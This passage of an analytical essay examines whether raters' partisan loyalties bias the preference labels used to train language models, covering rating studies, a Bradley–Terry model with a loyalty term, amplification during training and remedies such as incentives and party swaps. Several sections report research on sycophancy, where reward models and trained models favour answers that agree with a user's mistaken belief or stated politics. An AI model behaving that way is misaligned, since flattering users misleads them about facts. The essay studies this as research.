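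Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall had people compare anonymised answers from 24 models on 30 political topics, such as the death penalty and school vouchers. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 Americans made 180,126 evaluations, and both Democrats and Republicans saw nearly all the models as favouring Democratic views, though Republicans saw a stronger slant. Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, reports that Republicans perceived a left-leaning slant in the models of all eight companies in the study, and Democrats in those of seven.

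Party loyalty alone doesn't easily explain this. If Democrats had judged the answers only by whether they liked them, they should have called the left-leaning ones neutral. Democrats and Republicans seem to have noticed much of the same slant but disagreed about how large it was.

According to Hall's essay *AI's Political Architecture*, Republicans gave higher quality ratings to Republican-slanted answers than other people did, and Democrats did the same for Democratic-slanted ones. But Republicans, Democrats and independents all gave their highest ratings to answers without a slant. This last result may be partly circular. If the same people judged both slant and quality, they may have called an answer unslanted because they thought it was good.

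Hall says the questions in the study have no objectively correct answer, so the partisan gap in these ratings can't be counted as error. A rater who thinks the death penalty is wrong may sincerely find an answer more balanced if it includes less about deterrence. The ratings are useful to a developer who wants both parties to accept its model as fair, even if some raters are biased.

Raters with different politics can also agree about which of two texts is better. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) compared AI-written and human-written notes about disputed claims on Community Notes, the feature of the social network X that lets users add corrections to posts. Left-leaning, neutral and right-leaning raters all found the AI notes more helpful on average. The advantage was largest among neutral raters, at about 10 percentage points, and smallest among right-leaning ones. The researchers inferred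 raters' politics instead of asking which party they supported, and a note rated helpful may not be accurate.

### Crowd workers checking politicians' claims

Errors are easier to find in fact-checking, because raters' verdicts can be compared with those of experts. In *Can The Crowd Identify Misinformation Objectively?*, Roitero, Soprano and colleagues (2020) paid American crowd workers to judge 180 statements by politicians. Professional fact-checkers had already rated every statement, and the set included equal numbers from each of the two main parties in the United States and in Australia. The workers gave their party, political views and opinions on a border wall and environmental regulation. For each statement, they saw the speaker's name, searched for evidence and supplied a link to support their verdict.

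Roitero and colleagues report that workers' backgrounds affected their judgements. *The Many Dimensions of Truthfulness* (2021) reports that another crowdsourcing study found that raters' political background strongly affected how well they assessed political statements.

*In Crowd Veritas* (2025), by contrast, found no sign that workers overrated statements from their own party or underrated those from the other one, and workers' own affiliation didn't detectably affect their errors (p = 0.23). The speaker's party did matter, as workers overrated statements by the Australian Labor Party more than those by its main rival, the Liberal Party. Loyalty is unlikely to explain this if the workers barely knew the Australian parties. Perhaps the Labor statements in the sample just sounded more plausible.

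The null result is encouraging, but it concerns who made a claim rather than whom the claim helps. These can differ, since a Republican politician may say something that Republican voters would rather not hear. The result does fit the vaccine study mentioned earlier, in which raters' party influenced how they classified a comment's subject but not whether they thought somebody was vaccinated.

### How much of the disagreement is noise?

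Raters may instead disagree because many of them have no settled opinion. To test this, Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 cases in PRISM in which one person had rated answers to two nearly identical messages. In 20% of these cases, the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One participant greeted a chatbot with "Hello" three times, received the same friendly reply each time, and rated it 10, 50 and 100.

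Ghafouri and colleagues then examined 44 cases in which a rater gave the same reply, from the same model and to the same message, scores at least 15 points apart. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, meaning that the rater had no real preference. In another 14, the rater seemed to have made up a preference on the spot. One person scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 points one time and 54 another, perhaps because it first seemed balanced and then evasive. Only one case looked like a genuine opinion that hadn't fully settled. These proportions don't show how common non-attitudes are among all labels, because Ghafouri and colleagues picked the 44 cases for being inconsistent.

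They found similar problems in PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful requests to a chatbot were. When two requests were worded differently but meant the same thing, raters' scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One person gave 100 to a request for help with sabotaging a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a rewording of it.

However, random answers can't produce a gap between the parties, and they make a real gap look smaller. Suppose 60% of one party's raters and 40% of the other's would call an answer harmful, but 30% of the raters in each party click at random. The recorded figures would then be 57% and 43%, so the gap would shrink from 20 points to 14. Noise can help explain why Pandita and colleagues found so little agreement *within* each party, but not why the conservatives in Sap and colleagues' first study rated anti-Black posts as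 less racist.

Inconsistent raters could create a false party gap if one side had more of them and they tended to score harm higher or lower than other raters. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average than the more consistent half, which is why removing the least consistent people flipped the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. But ideology, like the other traits Ghafouri and colleagues examined, explained almost none of the variation in consistency. A developer who found a large partisan gap in harm ratings probably couldn't attribute it to one party's raters being more careless.

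The 18.6% may also include more than noise. A person who thinks nearly everything in the dataset is very harmful will give scores close to 100 and so look consistent, while someone who makes finer distinctions has more room to vary. Removing inconsistent raters could therefore remove some people with more permissive standards, along with those who have no opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues describe the lower scores as a bias that comes with inconsistency, but they can't tell which half of the raters was right about harm. They also leave open whether filtering raters this way produces a better reward model.

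Working conditions could also cause raters to disagree. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that raters under sustained stress may start to prefer different kinds of answers. If a company's raters all work under the same conditions, their preferences could shift together, and averaging their labels wouldn't remove the shift. There is no data on this hypothesis yet. If a company hired its liberal and conservative raters through different contractors, an effect of working conditions could easily be mistaken for a political one.

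### The test that is missing

To show that identity-protective reasoning makes preference labels wrong, researchers would need an outcome-switching test with known answers, given to raters whose politics they had recorded. No published study seems to have run such a test on working raters.

| Evidence | What people judged | Raters' politics in the analysis? | Known answers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sap and colleagues | Offensive and racist posts | Yes | No |
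| Pandita and colleagues | Offensive comments | Yes | Only for predictions about other groups |
| Kirk and colleagues | Chatbot replies | No | No |
| Ali and colleagues | Chatbot answers about gender | Yes | No |
| Sharma and colleagues | Replies to misconceptions | No | Yes |
| Westwood, Grimmer and Hall | Slant in chatbot answers | Yes | No |
| Roitero and colleagues | Politicians' statements | Yes | Yes |
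| *In Crowd Veritas* | Politicians' statements | Yes | Yes |

The two fact-checking studies come closest, but they used real statements that differed in wording, topic and difficulty. A worker who misjudges a Democrat's claim about taxes and gets a Republican's claim about crime right might just know more about crime. The studies also concern politicians' statements, whereas most preference labels compare two chatbot answers. The psychology experiments found an effect of 10 to 20 judgements in every hundred, and nobody yet knows whether that is about right for paid raters or far too high.

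Outsiders can't easily fill the gap with existing data. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that preference datasets don't reliably identify which rater gave which label, let alone how that person votes. AI companies could run the test on their own raters, and some may have done so privately.

Hall told Harrison in 2025 that he and his coauthors planned to study how people perceive slant when the facts are clear. He thought some people might see bias in an answer just because it stated the facts plainly. If raters react that way, they could mark down an accurate answer without believing any of it is false.

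## What does a biased label do to the trained model?

If some raters mark down accurate answers because the facts favour the other party, the harm depends on how the developer combines thousands of labels into a score and how hard it then pushes the model towards high scores. Some of the bias can cancel out when the labels are combined, but any that remains can grow during training.

### Adding the rater's politics to the formula

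Most reward models use a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives each answer a score, r, and turns the difference between two scores into the chance that a rater picks one answer over the other:

probability of choosing A over B = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

If two responses have equal scores, the predicted chance that a rater will choose either one is 50%. A lead of 0.4 raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 60%. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

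The formula ignores who the rater was, but we can add a term for it:

probability of choosing A over B = σ(r_A − r_B + b × g).

Here g is +1 if A suits the rater's side and −1 if it offends that side, and b is the strength of the rater's loyalty. Suppose b is 1 and a rater compares two answers about a crime study. A is more accurate and truly better by 0.4, but one party dislikes what it reports.

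| Raters | Share choosing A | Lead the reward model learns for A |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 60% | +0.40 |
| All from the side A suits | 80% | +1.40 |
| All from the side A offends | 35% | −0.60 |
| Half from each side | 58% | +0.32 |
| 80% from the side A offends | 44% | −0.23 |

The balanced pool still prefers the better answer, but the lopsided pool prefers the worse one, so a reward model trained on the lopsided pool's labels learns to score the worse answer higher. Hiring ten times as many raters from that pool wouldn't help, because it would only make the 44% estimate more precise.

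A loyalty of 1 is fairly strong: a rater choosing between two equally good answers picks the welcome one 73% of the time. The average effect in the psychology experiments implied about 64%, or a b of roughly 0.58. With that weaker loyalty, the lopsided pool would still choose A 51% of the time, and the offended side would need about 84% of the raters to reverse the result, compared with about two-thirds at a loyalty of 1. If A's true lead is larger than b, no mix of raters can reverse it, so the danger is mainly in close comparisons.

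The example also assumes that one answer is truly better. If the question were purely about values, there would be no true lead to recover, and the 44% would only measure this pool's preferences.

### When the bias cancels

Call A's true lead d. With half the raters on each side, the share choosing A is

½ × [σ(d + b) + σ(d − b)].

Because σ(−b) equals 1 − σ(b), this is exactly 50% when d is zero, and it rises as d rises. The better answer therefore always gets a majority, but a smaller one. This result requires the two sides to have equal numbers of raters, equally strong but opposing loyalties, and the same items to judge.

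Training on human feedback fails most obviously when one group of raters outnumbers another. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives the example of a college admissions chatbot whose customers are mostly well off. Most of them prefer answers that leave out a grant for low-income students, so training teaches the chatbot to mention it less, even to the students who need it. Siththaranjan and colleagues call a rater's identity "hidden context" because it affects the label but isn't given to the reward model. They prove that Bradley–Terry training then ranks answers by a voting rule called the Borda count, which scores each answer by the average share of raters who would prefer it to each alternative. Under this rule, raters can sometimes gain influence by misreporting their preferences, so a partisan could deliberately sway the model.

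Even when the two sides are equal in number, their biases don't cancel out if one side cares more. If the offended half shifts by 1.5 and the pleased half by 0.5, A gets 48% and loses. Left and right seem about equally biased on average across many topics, but one side's loyalty could easily be stronger on any one topic.

The two sides may also share a bias. In Kahan's gun-control experiment, many people in both parties seemed to expect a ban not to work. If every rater shifts by 1 against the answer reporting that the ban worked, that answer gets 35% no matter how the developer mixes the parties.

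Finally, a company could employ equal numbers of liberals and conservatives but send immigration questions to a contractor with mostly liberal raters and tax questions to one with mostly conservative raters. The labels on both topics would then be biased even though the workforce as a whole was balanced. Users who rate their own conversations sort themselves similarly, because they choose what to ask about.

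Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest training the reward model to estimate a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. A wide range would be a sign that some hidden factor is dividing the raters. In their experiment, this method exposed conflicts between labels for helpfulness and labels for harmlessness. Presumably it could also expose partisan splits, but could not show whether a split came from misread facts or from different values.

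### How training enlarges a small error

The developer then trains the language model to score well with this reward model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse what an ideal version of this step does. When there are only two possible answers, their result reduces to

new odds of B against A = old odds × e^(β × (r_B − r_A)),

where β is how hard the training pushes. Take the lopsided pool, which gave B a lead of 0.23, and a model that starts out giving each answer half the time. With β at 1, the model would give B 56% of the time, matching the share of raters who chose it. With β at 10 it would give B 90% of the time, and with β at 20, 99%. A modest majority among the raters has become a near-certainty in the model.

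By the same arithmetic, the balanced pool's bias changes the trained model's answers only slightly, because the reward model still ranks A first. The bias cut A's lead from 0.40 to 0.32, but with β at 10 the model would still give A 96% of the time, compared with 98% if the raters had been unbiased.

Training has little to amplify if the model almost never gives the worse answer. With β at 10, a model that initially gave B once in a thousand times would still give it less than 1% of the time after training. Shapira and colleagues also warn that a few answers with extremely high scores can reverse the direction of the change under strong optimization, so the average lead reliably predicts that direction only when optimization is weak.

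They tested the idea on factual questions in which a user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's reply. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them all with public reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions. They then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the highest-scoring one. As the number of answers to choose from grew, the selected answer agreed with the user's mistake more often on the questions where agreement had scored higher, and corrected the user more often on the rest.

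These factual errors favoured the user's belief rather than a party. Training can also amplify traits unrelated to truth. In *PRISM-X* (2026), people preferred longer replies, and models fine-tuned on people's preferences wrote first replies that were 71 characters longer on average. Nobody seems to have traced a known partisan bias from raters' labels to a finished model.

### A model that tells each side what it likes

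A reward model can score the same answer differently for different users, because it also reads the conversation, which may contain clues about the user's politics. Suppose users rate the answers in their own conversations, and the pool is balanced overall. The side that A offends makes up 80% of users who write "illegal immigrants" and 20% of those who write "undocumented migrants". With the numbers used above, raters prefer A 44% of the time in the first group and 71% in the second. A capable reward model can learn this difference, and the trained model will then give B to the first group and A to the second, although A is the better answer for both.

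Balancing the pool doesn't fix this, because the bias has to cancel within each kind of conversation, not just across the whole dataset. Shapira and colleagues make the same point about agreement in general, that a reward model can learn that agreeing is good even from data in which users argue both sides of an issue.

Giving each conversation to a randomly chosen rater would make the rater's politics independent of the user's. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that models become more sycophantic when the people who write the prompts also label the answers, but they haven't tested this. Random assignment wouldn't solve the whole problem, since raters seem to reward agreement with the user even when they aren't the user themselves. Another option is to subtract a penalty from the score whenever an answer endorses a user's false belief. This requires the developer to know which beliefs are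 false, so it can't be used for questions of value.

Finished models do behave somewhat like this. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on contentious topics in the United States, Britain and Australia, asking the same question in each side's preferred vocabulary, such as "undocumented migrants" or "illegal immigrants". Changing only the vocabulary reversed which side the model supported in 16.9% of pairs for open-weight models and 4.2% for closed commercial models. Telling the models that the user was liberal or conservative moved their answers towards the user's side, and had a much larger effect than stating the user's race, gender, age or education.

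The experiment doesn't show that raters caused any of this. A model could learn from ordinary text that people who write "illegal immigrants" usually go on to argue for tighter borders, and respond to the phrase with similar arguments. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues say their design cannot separate the possible causes.

### Reward models that lean

If partisan raters were tilting models, reward models should show the tilt, and in 2024 they seemed to. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) used an AI model to write 13,855 pairs of political statements, one left-leaning and one right-leaning on the same topic. Three public reward models, all trained on ordinary human preferences, gave higher average scores to the left-leaning statements. Fulay and colleagues also cite an earlier finding by Santurkar and colleagues that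 language models tended to move left after fine-tuning. Both results are consistent with left-leaning raters.

But Fulay and colleagues then trained their own reward models on true and false statements about science, everyday facts and Wikipedia entries, after removing the little political content they found. These models still favoured the left-leaning statements in 11 of 12 cases. Partisan raters are very unlikely to be the reason, because the models learned from answer keys rather than opinions.

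The models scored left-leaning statements higher on climate and labour unions, and right-leaning statements higher on taxes. The climate result may reflect left-leaning statements being closer to the scientific consensus, but that wouldn't explain the other two. Fulay and colleagues also checked whether the models leaned left because the true statements shared a writing style with the left-leaning ones. This explained the lean in only one of their four datasets, and they did not determine its source.

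Later work makes even the direction of the lean less certain. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) used seven reward models to score the possible answers to American opinion surveys, then compared the scores with how different groups had answered. The scores were closest to the answers of people from the South with less formal education, a group few people would associate with left-wing views, though it is far from uniformly conservative. Both studies included UltraRM and a reward model from the OpenAssistant project, so the disagreement is probably due in part to the method. The earlier study had models choose between two slogans, while Elle measured how closely their scores matched the spread of opinion in a survey.

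Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model, and *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) found that it can inherit values from that model, independently of raters. The researchers built reward models from Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, using identical preference labels and training settings. For a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever in one word, the Llama versions tended to rank words about achievement and independence higher, while the Gemma versions tended to rank words about love and friendship higher. The underlying language models already differed in the same way before any preference training.

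The gap narrowed as the researchers added labels and became small after about 100,000 comparisons, so raters' choices clearly matter. But two other reward models, which another team trained on more than 630,000 comparisons with a different method, still differed strikingly. These differences are in broad values rather than party politics, but they show that two companies could buy the same labels and end up with different models.

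### How close models are to each party's voters

Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) built *IssueBench*, the largest test of the stances models take when they help people write. They collected 212 political issues and 3,916 request templates, such as "write a blog about", from real conversations with chatbots. Combining each issue with each template, in neutral, positive and negative wording, gave about 2.5 million prompts.

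The published version, *IssueBench* (2026), covers ten models. For 20 of the issues, the researchers could compare the models' answers to neutral prompts with the opinions of American voters on a polling website, placing both on a scale from −1 (all oppose) to +1 (all support). On average, the models were 0.27 away from Democratic voters and 0.77 from Republican voters, and they were closer to the Democrats on 17 of the 20 issues.

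However, the models weren't simply copying Democrats. Democratic voters were almost evenly divided on the death penalty, at −0.04, while the models were around −0.5. Raters could still be the cause, because training can turn a small majority among them into a strong stance. The developers could also have produced this stance by training their models to value mercy. The ten models came from six model families and took very similar stances on nearly every issue. If raters were responsible, all those developers would need to have hired pools that leaned the same way. That is possible, but the developers also trained on much of the same internet text, which could explain the similarity.

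Röttger and colleagues decline to name a cause, because any choice a developer makes could affect a model's stances, and the choices interact. One possible cause is the pre-training text. Another is a general instruction with political side effects. For example, a model might support same-sex marriage because its developer trained it to encourage fairness and kindness, not because Democrats support it. Röttger and colleagues also caution that the 20 issues may not represent American politics, and that the website's visitors chose to take part.

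The method may also exaggerate the lean. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (Chalkidis, 2026) compared template prompts with more natural ones written by an AI model. With neutral requests, the templates made models appear to lean further in the direction the inserted phrase suggested. This was a case study of two models and six topics, so it doesn't show how far off IssueBench's own figures are.

Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026), in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, used similar prompts in Swedish before Sweden's 2026 election. All six models were closest to the Social Democrats, though some party always has to be the closest. The researchers concluded that no model clearly preferred any party, because the results depended on the issue and the task.

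Newer chatbots differ more from one another. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* describes a Washington Post test of six of them. Most leaned left, including Grok and Arya, whose makers present them as conservative alternatives, but Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both sides' views in 93% of cases. In Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's study of perceived slant, people saw four times as much left-wing slant in OpenAI's models as in Google's, according to Stanford's business school. Google may have hired different raters, or may just have trained its models to present both sides.

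### Tracing a lean back to the raters

A model's political lean is weak evidence about its raters, because it could come from the pre-training text, the base model, the developer's written policy or the way researchers measured it. On factual questions, a model may also side with one party more often because that party is right more often on the questions asked.

Even training on a nonpolitical topic can change a model's political answers. Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, trained one model to prefer sports teams from the American coasts and another to prefer teams from the South, expecting the first to become more liberal and the second more conservative. Both models' political answers differed substantially from the original model's, but the two usually gave similar answers, with no clear lean to the left or right.

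Raters' opinions might conceivably get into a model through labels on neutral subjects, such as recipes. In a small exploratory experiment, researchers trained four copies of a very small model on PRISM participants' choices in unguided conversations, one each for the United States, Britain, Chile and Mexico. No copy reliably matched its own country's survey opinions better than those of the other countries. The experiment had only about 600 comparisons per country, so it could have missed a modest effect, and it compared countries rather than parties.

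To show that raters caused a model's political lean, a developer would have to train the same base model several times on the same prompts and answers, changing only who labeled the answers. Ali and colleagues' experiment with ratings from liberals and conservatives came close to this. A version with checkable political claims would show whether partisan labels also make a model less accurate. Testing only the finished model could miss the effect of biased labels, because the developer might have corrected the lean afterwards.

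## Can blinding, pay for accuracy or better task design reduce the bias?

Collecting less biased labels would be better than trying to correct a model's political lean after training. The cheapest fixes keep the same raters and change what they see, what they earn or what they have to think about before answering. Paying raters for correct answers has the best experimental support, but it only works where somebody knows the correct answer.

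### Hiding who is speaking

In Ditto and colleagues' meta-analysis, attributing the same material to the other party changed people's judgements about as much as changing the content did. Blinding, which here means hiding the source, party or author from the rater, should remove the bias caused by attribution. It can't do much about the bias caused by content, because the content often reveals which side it helps.

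In 2008, Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015, *You Cannot be Serious*) asked a national sample of Americans for facts about the economy, such as the unemployment rate. For half of the sample, they added a reference to President Bush to each question. They measured partisan bias as the percentage of answers that erred in favour of the participant's own party, minus the percentage that erred against it. Mentioning Bush seemed to increase the bias, although the effect was only marginally significant. Even without the reference, the bias was still about 10 percentage points, presumably because people knew which party held the White House.

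Hiding the publisher may do even less. In an experiment on 921 Americans, removing the source from political headlines made no detectable difference to partisan bias. Hiding the source also makes people worse at telling true headlines from false ones, according to Sultan and colleagues.

How much a developer can hide depends on the task. Someone comparing two chatbot answers doesn't need to know which company made the model, and usually doesn't need to know how the user votes. Someone applying a harassment policy could read "a politician" instead of "a Republican senator", provided the policy treats all politicians alike. A fact-checker can judge "unemployment fell last year" without the speaker's name, but needs the name to judge "I voted against the war". A developer can't hide which side a persuasive essay for gun control takes, because the essay consists of arguments for that side.

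For some factual work, a developer could also hide the topic. A rater deciding which of two summaries describes a table correctly could see "treatment A" and "outcome B" instead of handgun bans and crime. Democrats and Republicans did about equally well on Kahan's skin-cream table, so this might remove most of the partisan gap. But it only works for questions that can be answered from the numbers alone. A rater who doesn't know that the table is about cities and guns can't judge whether the researchers should have adjusted for poverty.

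### Exchanging the parties

If a developer can't hide which political side a task involves, it may be able to swap the sides. In a swap test, the same rater judges two versions of an item at different times, such as a joke about a Democratic senator and later the same joke about a Republican one. The earlier check for double standards, by contrast, gave the two versions of a debate summary to different raters.

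A single reversal is weak evidence that a rater is biased, because raters can be inconsistent even when politics isn't involved. A developer would need many pairs to check whether a rater's reversals mostly favour one side.

Swapping the parties can also remove some of the bias. In the earlier crime-study example, raters chose the better answer 35% of the time when it offended their side and 80% of the time when it suited them. Suppose the developer could swap the parties without changing the quality of either answer, and had each rater judge both versions. Raters would then choose the better answer 58% of the time on average, the same as in a pool with equal numbers from each side. So a developer with mostly liberal raters could get the labels of a balanced pool, but would have to collect each label twice. As with a balanced pool, the bias would not fully cancel if raters punished unwelcome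 answers more than they rewarded welcome ones.

This only works if the two versions are equally good. That is plausible for tone, refusals to answer and invented scenarios, but not for most facts. "Republicans cut the corporate tax rate in 2017" is true, but it becomes false if "Republicans" is replaced with "Democrats".

With invented data, researchers can get around this by swapping the column headings but not the numbers, as Kahan did. Chung, Govindan and Pechenkina (2022), in *The effect of incentives on motivated numeracy amidst COVID-19*, did the same with a table about mask mandates and COVID-19 cases. The roughly 1,000 participants who had no reward for accuracy read the table more accurately when it suited their politics, by 4 to 5 percentage points per standard deviation of political fit. By that estimate, the strongest partisans would be about 17 points more accurate when the table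 supported their views than when it contradicted them. Tables like this are useful for testing raters but less useful for training models, because developers mostly need labels on answers about the real world.

### Paying for correct answers

Prior and colleagues also tried to make people care more about being right. They offered some participants $1 per correct answer in a 2004 survey and $2 in a 2008 survey, and limited the time for each question so that people couldn't easily look up the answers. In 2008, a third group received no money but read a message saying that the questions had right and wrong answers and that accuracy was really important. The table shows the 2008 results for partisans whose questions didn't mention Bush.

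| | Errors favouring own party | Correct answers | Errors against own party | Partisan bias (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No incentive | 38.3% | 33.2% | 28.4% | 9.9 |
| Appeal to accuracy | 34.9% | 33.5% | 31.6% | 3.4 |
| $2 per correct answer | 34.1% | 35.7% | 30.3% | 3.8 |

Both treatments cut the bias by roughly two-thirds. With the appeal, people gave barely more correct answers than before, but their mistakes favoured their own party less often. This is still an improvement for a developer, because more of the errors would cancel out.

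Across both surveys, payment reduced the bias from 11.5 points to 6.1, though the true reduction could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 10 points. *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (Bullock, Gerber and colleagues, 2015) reports similar results with different questions and samples. According to Prior and colleagues, paying for correct answers in that study shrank the gap between the parties by slightly more than half, and the gap shrank further when people could also earn money by answering "don't know". Bullock and colleagues conclude that the gulf between the parties over facts "may be more illusory than real".

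In four experiments on 3,364 Americans, offering up to a dollar for correctly judging political headlines also reduced partisan bias, by about 30%. Most of the improvement came from people accepting more true headlines that favoured the other side. In the first experiment, participants called 38% of these headlines true without payment and 52% with it. This is encouraging because rejecting unwelcome truths is the error most likely to harm AI feedback.

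An unpaid appeal was less effective here than in the economic survey. It raised belief in unwelcome true headlines from 35% to 44%, compared with 49% for payment, but didn't detectably reduce partisan bias overall.

Money can also work against accuracy. In one of the headline experiments, some participants could earn a bonus for predicting which headlines their own party would like, and then a second bonus for judging accuracy. They were not detectably better at telling true headlines from false ones than participants who were offered no bonus. A company that rewards raters for agreeing with one another could create the same conflict, particularly if most of them belong to one party, because the surest way to earn the bonus would then be to give the answer that party prefers.

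### Insincere answers or better thinking?

Paying people a dollar or two for accuracy could make their answers less partisan in two ways. Some people may know the truth but normally say something else to support their party, which political scientists call cheerleading, and payment might persuade them to be honest. Others may not know and make a partisan guess, for example that unemployment must be high because the other party is in power. Payment might persuade them to think a little longer.

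Prior and colleagues found that incentives reduced bias among people who knew a lot about politics but made no difference to people who knew little. The knowledgeable participants were more biased without incentives, and incentives removed that difference. This looks like cheerleading, where people give the answer that favors their party despite knowing a better one, because only people who know the better answer can hide it. But knowledgeable people are also better at working out an answer when they try, so the pattern also fits the explanation that incentives made them think better.

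The payments for "don't know" suggest that guessing matters as well. If everyone had known the right answer and concealed it, paying for right answers should have been enough to close the gap, but the gap narrowed further when people could also earn money by admitting they didn't know. *Partisan Bias in Surveys*, a 2019 review, leaves largely open how far people's answers reflect settled beliefs, cheerleading or something they construct on the spot.

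None of these experiments on facts and headlines required people to analyse data, and rewards for accuracy may affect that task differently. Chung and colleagues describe an experiment by Khanna and Sood (2018) that offered a reward for reading tables correctly. The reward reduced bias among some partisans but not others, and the sample contained few conservatives and nobody with low numeracy. Khanna and Sood announced the reward only after people had seen the table, so they were testing whether people would report what they had already understood. Chung and colleagues announced theirs beforehand, which also gives people a reason to read the table carefully. A developer should announce rewards beforehand too, since it wants raters to understand the evidence as well as report it honestly.

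A developer has less reason than a political scientist to care whether raters believe their labels. If a rater marks a correct answer as correct only to earn the bonus, the label is still right. But the cause of the bias affects which remedy to try. Raters who knowingly give their party's preferred answer may only need a reminder that the question is factual. For raters who are guessing, a "can't tell" button that pays as much as an ordinary answer would be more useful.

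The effects might be smaller for professional raters, who already risk losing work if they make too many mistakes, whereas survey participants lose nothing by giving answers that favor their party. Even so, ordinary work incentives don't seem to be enough to prevent bias, given how biased Hubeny and colleagues' online workers were.

The bigger obstacle is that developers can pay for accuracy only on items where they know the correct answer. A developer could hide such items among the others and pay bonuses on those, so that raters had to take every factual item seriously. The hidden items would have to include political ones, some with correct answers that favour each side, or raters would learn that their answers to political items aren't checked. Raters would also have to trust the developer's answer key. A conservative who thinks the developer is liberal may try to earn the bonus by guessing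 what a liberal would say, even when the answer in the key is different.

### Making the evidence easier to read

Some raters may get a political item wrong because the evidence is hard to understand, and a clearer display could help them. Yu and Opfer (2024), in *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*, gave 1,000 American adults either the handgun problem or the skin-cream problem from Kahan's experiment. Some saw the usual table first. Others saw two horizontal lines of equal length, one for the cities with a ban and one for the cities without. On each line, a green section showed the share of cities with less crime, and a red section showed the share with more. Because the lines are equally long, a reader can compare the shares by eye without calculating percentages.

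Accuracy was 43% with the table and 56% with the number lines. Yu and Opfer's summary describes this as "75 percent greater accuracy", but the 75% is the increase in the odds of a correct answer. Accuracy rose by 13 percentage points, and 44% of people using the number lines still chose the wrong one of two possible answers.

The lines didn't clearly narrow the partisan gap. If the lines reduced political bias, they should have helped more with the gun problem than with the skin cream problem, as Yu and Opfer had predicted, but they helped about equally with both. The gap between liberals and conservatives on the gun problem looked somewhat smaller with the lines than with the table, but the reduction wasn't statistically significant.

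Yu and Opfer also failed to replicate motivated numeracy when they used participants' political identity. They did find something like it in an unplanned analysis that used the opinions participants had given about guns or skin creams before seeing the data. More numerate people had an advantage only when the data agreed with their earlier opinion. This pattern was just as strong with number lines as with tables. It also appeared for skin cream, on which neither party has a position, so group loyalty is an unlikely explanation. Yu and Opfer suggest that numerate people may be overconfident.

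The experiment is hard to rely on for several reasons. Only 21% of the participants were Republicans, and participants' politics correlated only weakly with their views on gun control (r = 0.24), so this was a poor sample for detecting a partisan gap. On average, people read the gun data about as well when it agreed with their earlier opinion (50%) as when it didn't (52%), which left little bias for the lines to remove. More numerate participants also did worse than others whenever the right answer was that crime or the rash had decreased, which is strange for a problem that needs arithmetic.

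The result still fits what Sultan and colleagues found when they put people under time pressure. Making a judgement harder or easier changes how often people are right, but seems to have little effect on which way they lean. A developer should probably use clear displays anyway, because they help raters be accurate. The developer could also make raters enter both percentages before choosing an answer, so that they can't stop at a first impression they like.

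### Asking raters to reflect

Another approach is to ask raters how their own background affects their judgement. Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues tried this with 30 crowd workers in *Label from Somewhere* (2026). The workers first described their ethnicity, gender and ability, and how these had affected their lives. They then rated the fairness of two advertisements, one for a secretary and one for luxury beauty products. Finally, they highlighted passages that seemed fair or unfair, marked which parts of their identity felt relevant to each, and explained why.

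Some workers noticed things they had missed. One had rated the job advertisement "very fair", but on reflection saw that asking for native English speakers would exclude fluent bilingual people. Several wrote about experiences they couldn't judge because they had never had them. Others found the exercise uncomfortable, especially when it brought back painful memories or made them feel guilty about their advantages. Some gave one- or two-word answers that explained nothing. The task took 32 minutes on average for two texts, which would be far too slow for most rating work.

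Arzberger and colleagues designed their study to understand how people reason about fairness, and it suits that purpose, but it can't show that reflection reduces bias. It had no comparison group, so the worker who changed her mind about the job advertisement might have done so after simply reading it again. It also had no correct answer to show whether the second judgement was better than the first. The texts were about gender, beauty and employment rather than party politics.

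There are also reasons to doubt that reflection would reduce identity-protective reasoning. A rater who has found a flaw in an unwelcome study will probably just describe that flaw when asked to explain the label. And if mentioning President Bush can make people slightly more partisan, asking raters about their political identity just before a political item might do the same. A developer who wanted to try reflection should randomly assign some raters to reflect and others to reread the item, then compare how much each group's labels depend on which side the item favours.

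### Which remedies to try first

The remedies below are in rough order of how well the evidence supports them as ways to narrow a partisan gap.

| Remedy | Effect on the partisan gap | Usable without an answer key? |
|---|---|---|
| Payment for accuracy | Fell by about a third to a half in several experiments on facts and headlines | No |
| Appeal to accuracy | Fell by about two-thirds in one experiment, with no clear fall in another | Only if the question has a right answer |
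| Hiding political cues | Small or undetectable change | Yes |
| Exchanging the parties | Cancels in theory, if both versions are equally good | Yes |
| Number lines | No clear change, though accuracy improved | Yes, for numerical evidence |
| Reflection on identity | Unknown | Yes |

Asking raters to be accurate costs almost nothing, so a developer might as well start with that and add bonuses for correct answers on hidden test items if the gap remains. The developer can also remove names that raters don't need. Swap tests are more valuable than their place in the table suggests, because the developer can use them to check whether any of the other remedies has worked on its own raters.

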